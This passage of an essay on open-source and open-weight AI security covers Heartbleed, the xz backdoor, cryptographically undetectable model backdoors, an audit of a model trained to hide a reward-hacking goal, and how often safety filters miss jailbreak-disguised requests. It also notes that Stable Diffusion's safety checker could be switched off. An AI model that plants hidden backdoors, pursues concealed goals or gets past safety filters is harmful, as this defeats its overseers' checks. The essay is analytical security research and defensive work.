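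*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 2020. The number of known flaws per line of OpenBSD code fell in almost every release, although newly written code did not become reliably safer. Half the flaws lasted more than 477 days, and one in ten lasted more than seven years. Flaws in the Firefox browser lasted a median of 308 days. Shi and colleagues attribute the shorter time partly to Firefox's larger community of developers and its frequent test versions, which fits Raymond's mechanism. But Firefox also had almost ten times as many flaws per line, so finding them sooner did not make it safer than OpenBSD.

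*Is open source security a myth* comments that a median lifetime of 2.6 years for security flaws seems to refute Raymond. The figure is evidence against the idea that open scrutiny finds such flaws *quickly*, but it isn't evidence that closed software does better. The article notes that nobody had yet compared the two comprehensively.

### More developers, more flaws

Linus's law suggests that code more people have worked on should have fewer security flaws. Meneely and Williams tested this in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), using records of who had changed each file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a known security flaw as files changed by fewer. A year later, they updated their Linux data and repeated the analysis on two more open-source projects, the PHP programming language and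 the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as files changed by fewer.

These are correlations, which could arise simply because important and complicated files need more changes, attract more developers and contain more mistakes. Changing a file is also different from checking it. A 2014 study by Meneely and colleagues examined checking more directly, using 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, in which developers check one another's changes. Files that more people had reviewed were more likely to have security flaws that the reviews had missed, after allowing for the size of the file. Files were less likely to have such flaws when the reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed security flaws. For security, the reviewers' experience therefore seems to matter more than their number.

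### Heartbleed, xz and GitLab

The best-known failure of open scrutiny is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check it. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of other data from the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was released in 2012, and anyone could have read it during the two years before the flaw was disclosed in April 2014.

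Few people were reading the code of projects such as OpenSSL, which was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. Schneier (2020) notes in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* that publishing code lets people evaluate it but doesn't mean anyone has.

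After Heartbleed, technology companies paid for full-time OpenSSL developers through a new fund. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 the number of changes per month had tripled, the code had become much simpler, and developers had found and fixed 91 security flaws. Counting known flaws would have made OpenSSL look safer before Heartbleed than after this work. The same problem affects every study that measures security by counting reported flaws, including the studies of OpenBSD and Linux.

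Heartbleed also bears on Rescorla's calculation. A Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time, after it had gone unreported for two years. This would be a remarkable coincidence if flaws came to light at random from an enormous supply, but it is less surprising if skilled people tend to look in the same places at the same time. In that case, p is higher than Rescorla's model implies and reporting flaws does more good.

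Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz, a file-compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Much of the malicious code was in binary files labeled as test data, which people can't read the way they read source code. The script that activated it was in the packages sent to users but not in the public code repository.

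Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing database software, noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than expected. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and reported it on March 29, 2024, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the compromised releases. Openness helped, because Freund could examine the software without asking anyone's permission. But nobody had found the backdoor by reviewing the project, and a better-written one might not have caused a delay. Raymond's self-selecting volunteers are likely to be competent, but the process doesn't screen out dishonest ones.

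A flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and build their software, went unreported for much longer. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reports that it affected every version since 7.0, released in 2014. GitLab fixed it on October 21, 2026, and gave it the maximum severity score of 10. It let an attacker run code on a customer's own GitLab server without logging in, under conditions that GitLab did not reveal. The flaw was in Onigmo, an open-source component that processes text-search patterns and comes with the Ruby programming language. GitLab had no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

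The researcher who reported it, known as joaxcar, had reported three other serious flaws in the same component within a month. A few weeks of one expert's attention did more to expose flaws than twelve years of availability. Such attention used to be scarce, but AI systems that search code can now supply more of it. The cluster of four also violates Anderson's assumption that flaws are independent, much as the attacks on the banks' PIN processors did. It suggests that a component no one has examined closely may hold several flaws that a specialist can find quickly.

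### Reading code and inspecting weights

Once someone noticed Heartbleed, fixing it took a few lines of code that compared a message's stated length with its real length. Anyone could see what had been missing, find out who had written the faulty code and when, and confirm that the new lines solved the problem. In a language model such as gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, none of the billions of parameters stands for a rule such as "refuse requests for malware". The model's behavior comes from arithmetic on huge numbers of them at once, so a researcher who finds a fault usually can't say which parameters cause it or what else would change if someone altered them. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and training code, which many open releases leave out.

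Published weights still give outsiders much more access than a hosted model does. Outsiders can run as many tests as they can afford without anyone watching, and they can record the model's internal activity as it produces an answer. They can also calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a bad response, instead of guessing.

| What an outsider can do | Open-source software | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
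|---|---|---|---|
| Read how it works | Yes, line by line | In part, by studying internal activity | No |
| Test it privately and without limit | Yes | Yes | No, the developer sees the queries and can close the account |
| Trace a fault to its cause | Usually, to particular lines | Sometimes, to a pattern of activity | Rarely |
| Keep testing the same version | Yes | Yes | Until the developer changes it |

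An experiment at Anthropic suggests that access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors find its flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting known errors in the automated graders used in its training. They asked four teams, who knew nothing about the goal, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The trial was very small, with only four teams and one model. The successful teams also had the training data, which people who download an open model usually lack, so their success probably overstates what people could find with the weights alone.

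Outsiders have nonetheless used published weights to find faults that would have been hard to establish without them. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. Its researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, because tests through DeepSeek's app could not have separated the model's behavior from the company's filters. In ordinary programming tasks, 19% of the code the model wrote had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planned this and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

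In a second case, in October 2025, the researcher Lennart Finke looked directly at the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, examining the numbers that represent each word or fragment in their vocabulary. Some phrases from Chinese adult and gambling websites had unusually large values. Finke concluded that the training data, which OpenAI had not published, included such text. This inspection revealed something about the models' training data but very little about how the models would behave.

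Rival developers also have strong reasons to look for flaws. *Media Monitor* describes a September 2026 Anthropic report arguing that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so readers have reason to check its claims, and other laboratories can do so because the model's weights are public.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The xz backdoor escaped review partly because its author put it in files that people couldn't read. A model's weights are all unreadable in this way, so a developer might be able to hide a backdoor in them that no one would ever find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible in some circumstances.

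"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays a contractor to train a model to approve or reject loans. The contractor wants to turn any rejection into an approval by making tiny changes to the application. The paper's first method uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The contractor adds a backdoor that checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature and, if they do, reverses the decision. To trigger the backdoor by accident, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no practical computer can do. The bank could therefore test the model for as long as it liked without finding an application that an honestly trained model would have decided differently. The method works for any model. The xz backdoor similarly responded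 only to commands signed with its author's key.

Someone with the weights might notice the extra component, so Goldwasser and colleagues devised a second method that adds no component. It applies to some training procedures that begin by drawing random numbers. The contractor draws them from a slightly different distribution, with a hidden pattern that lets anyone who knows it easily manipulate the finished model. Even an inspector with the complete weights and the training data can't tell this model from one trained without the pattern, unless they solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

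The second proof covers only certain simple kinds of model, and nobody has extended it to large language models trained in the usual way. It therefore doesn't show how common such backdoors are. It does rule out a general guarantee that enough inspection will find every flaw, and Linus's law could apply to models only if something like that guarantee held. An operator may still be able to disarm a backdoor without detecting it. One approach the paper discusses is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and combine the answers. The noise disrupts the tiny changes that the attacker relies on.

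Cruder backdoors are easier to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Microsoft researchers published in February 2026, describes a scanner that detects language models trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Such models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the behavior, so the scanner prompts them to reproduce fragments of their training data and then tests which fragments set off unusual internal activity. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on hosted ones. It also depends on the attacker using an ordinary method, and an attacker who has read the paper can try another.

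### Where a discovery goes

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who can act on it hear about it. Software has had institutions for sharing this information since the 1990s. Researchers report a flaw privately, the developer prepares a fix, and the flaw receives a public identification number that every affected company can look up. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, argues that AI has no equivalent. People who find a flaw in a model may post it on social media or write to one company, while other companies whose models share the flaw never learn of it. Some researchers keep quiet because a developer's terms of service forbid the tests they ran, and they fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

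Longpre and colleagues propose three changes. Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the fault and lists who else it may affect. Developers would set up programs to receive these reports, covering harmful behavior as well as conventional security holes, and would promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A coordination center would pass each report to every developer, operator and public body that needs it.

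Open weights remove one of these obstacles, since a researcher who runs a private copy has no account to lose. They can also make large-scale paid scrutiny possible. Alongside its gpt-oss models, OpenAI announced a public contest with a $500,000 prize fund for finding new faults in the smaller one. Heartbleed had shown that skilled people may lack a reason to look for flaws. The contest gave them one, though only for one model and for a limited time.

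The coordination center matters more for open models, because the original developer is only one of many parties that need the report, and no one has a complete list of the others. A public announcement would reach the most operators, but it would also reach attackers. In Rescorla's terms, C_pub keeps growing as long as operators run the faulty copy.

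## Whether community fixes reach the copies in use

In open-source software, the worst delays in closing a security hole often come after a good fix exists. Open-weight models have the same delays but lack most of the systems that software projects have built to shorten them.

### The route of a software fix

After someone reports a flaw, a maintainer repairs the code and the project releases a new version. Most users never download that version, because they have the code only as a component of another product. The makers of those products have to repackage the fix, and whoever runs a product has to install the update. One flaw can require this work at dozens of companies. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on their fixes when attackers began probing a flaw called Java4Shell in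 November 2026.

The best numbers on the later stages concern Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to record events. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The maintainers released a fix within days, but developers still downloaded vulnerable versions more than 42 million times in 2025, or 13% of all Log4j downloads, according to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). Sonatype can count these downloads because it runs Maven Central, the main public store of Java components. The share was higher in an earlier count, which Sonatype announced in *Critical Log4j Vulnerability Still Being Downloaded 40% of the Time*.

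The vulnerable share varies widely by country. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports 29% in India and 28% in China, but 9% in the United States and 8% in France. These are shares of downloads, not of machines. An automated system that rebuilds a program every hour may download the same old file each time, which inflates the count, while a server untouched since 2020 isn't counted. The 13% average therefore measures how often developers put a well-known flaw into new builds, but not how many systems still have it.

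Few teams choose an old version of a library deliberately. Somebody sets a specific version number in a configuration file, colleagues copy the file into new projects, and nobody checks the number again. Often the library is bundled inside another, so no team thinks of it as theirs. The lack of a fix is rarely the reason. Sonatype found that about 95% of the vulnerable components developers downloaded had a safer version available, and only about 0.5% had no fix.

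Whether a fix reaches the copies in use also depends on how much work it takes to switch. Replacing Log4j with a fixed version doesn't normally break the program that uses it. A component called commons-lang is harder to replace, because the old 2.6 version is incompatible with the 3.x line that contains the fix, so developers have to rewrite code to upgrade. After the fix came out in July 2025, 99.88% of downloads were still of the vulnerable version. Replacing a language model is more like replacing commons-lang, since a new model may answer every question a little differently and the operator has to test the whole application again.

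### Alpine's GitLab server

An operator can also remain vulnerable after installing an update. This happened in October 2026 to Alpine Linux, a small, security-oriented version of Linux whose project manages its code on its own GitLab server. The flaw was again in Onigmo, Ruby's text-search component. GitLab released a fix on October 12. Alpine Linux's *GitLab security incident* (2026) describes what followed.

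On October 13, Alpine's staff upgraded the server but mistakenly installed version 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5, which had the fix. A week later, an attacker registered an account and began sending the server crafted files. The attack crashed GitLab processes eight times, and in four of those crashes the attacker got partway through the exploit before it failed. On October 22, the staff upgraded again, this time to 19.3.6, which came out after the fix.

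The server was still vulnerable because GitLab had fixed the flaw only in the copy of Ruby that it includes in its official packages, and Alpine had built its server with standard Ruby. The Ruby project didn't release its own fix until October 23. Alpine's staff discovered the problem on October 26, after the attacker had tried again, and they rebuilt the server from scratch. They found no evidence that the attacker had run any code on it, but they couldn't be certain because some of the logs no longer existed.

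Alpine also publishes its GitLab package for others to use, so its omission affected them too. Copies of Alpine's version 19.3.6 downloaded before October 27 contained the flaw, while later copies with the same version number contained the repair. People can rely on a version number to confirm that a fix is present only if everyone who repackages the software builds it the same way.

This security-minded team took two weeks to respond to a flaw with the maximum severity score. They could at least look up which version of Ruby contained the repair, check which version their server was using, and tell their users exactly what to install. An operator of a modified language model usually can't do any of these things.

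### What a repair to a model looks like

Repairing a model usually means training it further until the fault goes away, and the result can take several forms.

The simplest form of fix is a new checkpoint, a complete new set of weights. It replaces the old file, so an operator doesn't have to combine anything, but it may be tens or hundreds of gigabytes. It also doesn't fix models already derived from the old version. A hospital that has fine-tuned the old one on its clinical notes would have to repeat that work on the new checkpoint.

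A repair can also be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator loads alongside the original. The most common kind, LoRA, dates from 2021. Suppose one layer of a model contains a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. An adapter therefore takes relatively little computing to make and little data to send, but it fits only the model it was trained for, and the operator can choose not to load it.

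The third form is a weight difference. Subtracting the original model's weights, m, from the repaired model's weights, m′, gives a list of changes, Δ = m′ − m. Anyone with a related model of the same shape can add Δ to it without training. This is the closest thing to a software patch, and it holds the most promise for derivatives. If a derivative's maker changed the original by δ, adding the repair gives m + δ + Δ, which ideally has both the maker's improvements and the repair. This works only if the two sets of changes don't interfere.

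### Carrying a repair to related models

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well such differences carry over between versions of a model. Meta had published Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 each as both a raw text predictor and a trained assistant. The researchers calculated what the assistant training had changed in version 3.1 and added those changes to the raw version 3.0. The model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 34.5% to 76.6%, the same as Meta's 3.0 assistant. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 55.6% to 82.8%, slightly better than Meta's assistant.

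Software developers call this backporting, which means adapting a new fix to an old version for people who can't upgrade. It matters for open models because a derivative usually stays on the version its maker started from. Lin and colleagues also transferred changes from an old version to a newer one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish and added the changes to the 3.1 assistant, whose score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%. A community that had customized an old model could use this method to move to a corrected version without repeating its training. It slightly lowered the score for Sinhala, where the newer model was already better than the fine-tuned old one.

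A second experiment shows how badly the method can fail. It used OLMo 2, a model whose developers had published snapshots from different points in its training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five snapshots on the same mathematics problems and added each one's weight changes to the other snapshots. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on school mathematics before any fine-tuning. Adding the fourth snapshot's changes raised its score to 77.1%, higher than fine-tuning it directly did, but adding the second snapshot's changes lowered it to 17.3%.

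| Changes added to the last OLMo 2 snapshot | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From the fourth snapshot | 77.1% |
| From the third snapshot | 70.3% |
| From the second snapshot | 17.3% |
| From the first snapshot | 19.6% |
| None, but fine-tuned directly | 75.5% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when two models are close together, meaning one can move the weights in a straight line from one model to the other without ruining performance along the way. Further fine-tuning raised even the worst combination to 78.7%, but it requires the training data and computing power that the method was supposed to save.

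When a programmer applies a software patch to code that someone has since rewritten, the tool normally stops and reports a conflict. Adding one list of numbers to another of the same length never produces such a warning, so someone has to test the result to distinguish the model that scored 77.1% from the one that scored 17.3%.

These experiments measured abilities, and a safety repair might behave differently. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) tested a repair on models that had lost some of their safety training during ordinary fine-tuning. They added a "safety vector", a weight difference that represents safe behavior. This cut the share of harmful responses from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models whose weights had all been retrained. The models kept most of what they had learned from the fine-tuning. Developers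 of derivative models who are willing to apply such a repair can therefore restore much of the lost protection with little effort, at least when the derivative is close to a known original.

### Finding the derivatives

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, the kind of version-controlled folder that programmers use for code. A developer can replace a file with a corrected one and keep a record of the change. A program that loads the model by name fetches the current file by default, so some operators get corrections without doing anything. Operators who want stable behavior specify an exact version or keep their own copy, and they stay on the old weights until they decide to change. Derivatives are in separate repositories with different owners, and nothing updates them when the original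 changes, so their makers first have to learn that a fix exists.

A developer would need to know who those owners are to notify them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one tree, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives over five generations, but only 18 come directly from it. Five of those are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantizations, which are compressed copies that store each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In the deepest trees, some models are nearly 40 generations from the original.

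A repair that has to pass from maker to maker can get lost at each step. Suppose every maker has an 80% chance of rebuilding a derivative after its parent is repaired. A model five steps from the original then gets the repair with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 40 steps the chance is about 0.01%. But such long chains are unusual. Many of the trees that Laufer and colleagues studied are broad and shallow, with most derivatives close to the original, so a developer could reach many makers directly if the records were complete.

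The trees include a link between two models only if the uploader logged it, and they leave out anything that people share elsewhere or keep on their own machines. About a third of the models have no model card, the document that explains what a model is for and how its developer tested it. Cards are much more common among models with recorded relatives, but a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates that a program wrote them. Someone who finds a fault in a popular model can list many of its descendants, but often can't tell from the documentation how each differs from its parent or whether a weight difference is likely to work on it.

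Developers have tried to use licenses to keep copies up to date. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license, which requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But such terms can disappear when people modify a model. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 recorded cases of one model being derived from another and found that the license changed in 15% of them, usually toward fewer restrictions and sometimes contrary to the original's terms. People who made derivatives tended to drop certain licenses, including OpenRAIL-M.

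### Checking that a repair worked

A software team that fixes a flaw can write a test that triggers it, confirm that the test now passes, and run thousands of older tests to check that nothing else broke. These tests take little effort to run and give the same result each time, but a model's faults usually appear only some of the time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand conversations, a tester could easily try a hundred prompts and see nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 representative prompts without a single bad answer, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Someone also has to judge the answers, and the result applies only to that version of the model.

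Side effects are harder to find because they can appear anywhere. When Lin and colleagues added the version 3.1 changes to Llama 3.0, the resulting model matched or beat Meta's assistant on five of their six tests. On the sixth, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 25.9%, compared with 31.5% for Meta's assistant. An operator who had run only the other five tests would have missed this shortfall. A large company can afford broad testing, but the maker of a small derivative may have neither the money nor the original developer's test sets.

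### The retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1

The best example of community repair is DeepSeek-R1, whose weights came out in January 2025. The model often refused to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or answered with official slogans. DeepSeek was unlikely to correct this, since Chinese rules require AI services to respect the government's political limits, but the open weights let others correct it.

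Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776 in February 2025. It had experts list about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained the model to answer. On more than 1,000 test questions, the company found that the retrained model answered where the original had evaded, with reasoning scores close to the original's. In April, Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, trained on about 350,000 examples covering the disputed topics and 110,000 more on safety. Microsoft reported that this model responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, which matched Perplexity's version and was 2.2 times the original's rate, and that it produced less harmful content than either. Both repairs came within three months of the original model's release, and anyone could download them.

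The repair was less durable than those scores suggest. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version that Perplexity had also retrained. The full-precision model kept the correction, but a quantized copy again gave answers in line with the Chinese government's positions. Compression had unintentionally brought back part of the fault. An operator who knew that R1 1776 had passed its tests and downloaded a compressed copy to save memory could have had the old behavior under the new name, as Alpine's users had the old flaw under a new version number.

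DeepSeek's original also stayed available, and its license allowed anyone to keep using it. CrowdStrike's November 2025 findings of insecure code came from those original weights, and neither retraining had targeted that fault. DeepSeek had released an updated R1 that May. A developer known as xlr8harder, who tests whether chatbots will discuss controversial subjects, found it the most restrictive DeepSeek model up to then on criticism of the Chinese government. People who wanted the update's better reasoning without the censorship needed a new fix.

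Users who wanted uncensored answers still benefited, because a better version existed and switching to it was easy. The repair could not help people who didn't know about the fault or were using someone else's product built on the original.

### Who is obliged to fix

Volunteers and competitors repaired DeepSeek-R1 by choice. The European Union has begun to require some kinds of repair, and it treats software and models very differently. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. The AI Act, adopted the same year, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models.

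| | Cyber Resilience Act: software products | AI Act: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Repair after release | Free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years | No general duty to repair; developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk |
| Delivery | Automatic security updates, on by default where suitable | No equivalent |
| Record of components | A machine-readable list covering at least the main ones | Technical documentation, from which most open models are exempt |
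| Someone who modifies the product | Takes on the manufacturer's duties after a substantial modification, if they then supply it commercially | Takes on a developer's duties, for the modification only, if it is large enough |

The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the stage at which Log4j fixes stalled. A company that sells a product containing an open-source library is also responsible for flaws in that library. It must report any flaw it finds to the library's maintainers and share any fix it writes with them. Unpaid volunteers who publish code have no such duties, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter ones. From September 2026, the law as adopted requires companies to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Most of its other duties don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of whether they work.

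Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, those who modify a model take on developer's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original. Hardly any derivative comes close. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. If the 460,000 examples that Microsoft used averaged 2,000 tokens each, one pass through them would total 920 million tokens, about 0.006% of that amount. Even a modifier above the threshold would mainly have to document the change and respect copyright. The threshold spares small projects duties they couldn't meet, but it depends on the computing power a modification uses rather than its effect, and a modification that uses little can remove a safeguard as easily as add one.

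The two laws overlap when a company builds a model into a product. If a manufacturer sells customer-service software that runs on a downloaded model, and attackers can use a weakness in the model to steal customers' data, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to address the weakness. That would help with the neglected assistants that make open weights most useful to attackers. The requirement wouldn't cover a model that flatters its users or gives bad medical advice, because those faults aren't security flaws. It's also debatable whether a weights file published by itself counts as software under the Act, which defines software as computer code.

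The AI Act allows the Commission to order developers of the most capable models to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A developer of open weights could comply by taking down its own files and asking hosting sites to do the same. Neither law requires private individuals who already have a copy to install a correction or delete the file.

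## Filters and hosting rules added downstream

An operator who can't repair a model can still filter its inputs and outputs, usually with a separate classifier that checks each prompt or answer against a policy and passes or blocks it. Hosting sites and payment firms can act earlier by making harmful derivative models harder to obtain.

### How a filter works

When someone types a question into a filtered service, the operator's software sends it to the filter first. If the question passes, the main model writes an answer. The software may check the answer too, which catches some requests that looked harmless. Many filters produce a score, such as a 70% probability that the text breaks the policy, and the operator sets the score at which the software blocks the text.

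OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts two ways of building a filter. In the older way, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and a classifier is trained to reproduce the labels. The classifier doesn't take the policy as input, so changing the policy means retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released with open weights in October 2025, take both the policy and the text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and revise it the next day without retraining the model.

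This flexibility makes the filter slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, and in some product launches such checks have taken up to 16% of the computing power. To save time, OpenAI often runs a small, fast classifier over everything and sends only the suspicious material to the slower tool. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In one test, a filter had to apply several policies to each text and get every one right. The larger open model succeeded 46.3% of the time, and OpenAI's internal tool 52.2%.

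Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, was an early open filter of the older kind. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its versions with newer rivals, using a score that combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On prompts, the first Llama Guard scored 39.9% and the third 73.1%, but the fourth fell to 66.5%. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 87.0%, and the best filter, PolyGuard-8B, scored 91.2%. Most filters did worse on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, which can contain dangerous instructions even when the model then refuses.

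### Misses and false alarms

A filter can miss harmful text or block harmless text, and a single accuracy score doesn't separate these two errors. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured both, using 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba), strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard (a commercial service) | 89.6% | 20.3% |
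| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The zeros overstate the filters' accuracy, because the researchers deliberately left out borderline prompts. Real users often ask borderline questions. For example, a nurse might ask what dose of a drug is fatal. On a different test set in *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the items.

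Miss rates also depend on the test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and a larger ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. An operator can also use an ordinary language model as a filter, but the results vary widely. Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of harmless ones, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones.

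Filters have even more trouble with disguised requests. Waibl and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests into common jailbreaks, such as role-play or coded text. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones, which suggests that it was reacting to the jailbreak rather than the content of the request. When the request was drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, the median system caught only 11.6%.

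### Choosing a setting

Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. In Waibl and colleagues' test, the filter catches 94.9% of harmful prompts if the operator also blocks controversial ones, and 82.3% if not. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the strict setting blocks 5% of harmless prompts while the loose one blocks 1%. These false-alarm rates are invented for illustration. At the measured catch rates, the strict setting would miss 51 harmful prompts a day and block 4,950 harmless ones, while the loose setting would miss 177 and block 990.

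| Result per day | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that get through | 51 | 177 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 4,950 | 990 |
| Share of blocked prompts that are harmful | 16% | 45% |

The strict setting stops 126 more harmful prompts and blocks 3,960 more harmless ones, or about 31 for each additional harmful prompt stopped. Hu gives a general formula for weighing a filter's errors, R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss, where π is the share of prompts that are harmful, FA and Miss are the rates of false alarms and misses, and λ is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. With the numbers above, the strict setting is better if λ is more than about 31. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful, that threshold would fall to about 3. A tutoring app for children and a tool for security researchers should therefore choose different settings, and an operator who knows the customers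 can make that choice better than the model's original developer.

The calculation treats each prompt separately, but a determined user will reword a blocked request. If each new wording had an independent 5.1% chance of getting past the strict filter, a user who made ten attempts would have a 41% chance of getting through at least once. A hosted service can suspend accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly.

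### Who runs the filter

As AISI noted of external safeguards in general, filters help honest operators and stop unskilled misusers, but an operator can leave them out. According to OpenAI's announcement, developers decide how, "if at all", to use gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts.

Waibl and colleagues needed many harmful answers to test filters, so they got them from an uncensored derivative of an open model by the French company Mistral. The best filters caught about 95% of those answers, but someone who runs the same derivative at home without a filter sees all of them.

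### Hosts, stores and payment firms

A few companies can restrict many operators at once. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a derivative model so that new users can't download it there, but anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere.

Paid inference services run open models on their own servers. They see the prompts, so they can filter them and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. These controls are most effective for the largest open models, which few people can run themselves, and least effective for models that work on a home computer. Apple and Google can remove an app built around an open model, but people can still run the model on a PC without an app store.

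Payment firms can refuse to process a site's payments, even though they never handle the models. If they refuse, a site that sells subscriptions or credits has to change its rules or find another source of income. Sites that charge nothing are much less exposed to this pressure.

### Open image generators

Image generators provide the longest test of these controls. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, came with a safety checker that converted each finished picture into a list of numbers representing its content and compared it with stored lists for 17 concepts, most of them sexual. If any match was too close, the checker replaced the picture with a black rectangle. The checker was separate from the image model, and users could turn it off by changing a line of code.

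Users also fine-tuned the model to depict particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 derivatives tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They were downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most of these derivatives were LoRA adapters, which someone with a good graphics card could make in 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. Of about 2,000 deepfake derivatives that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

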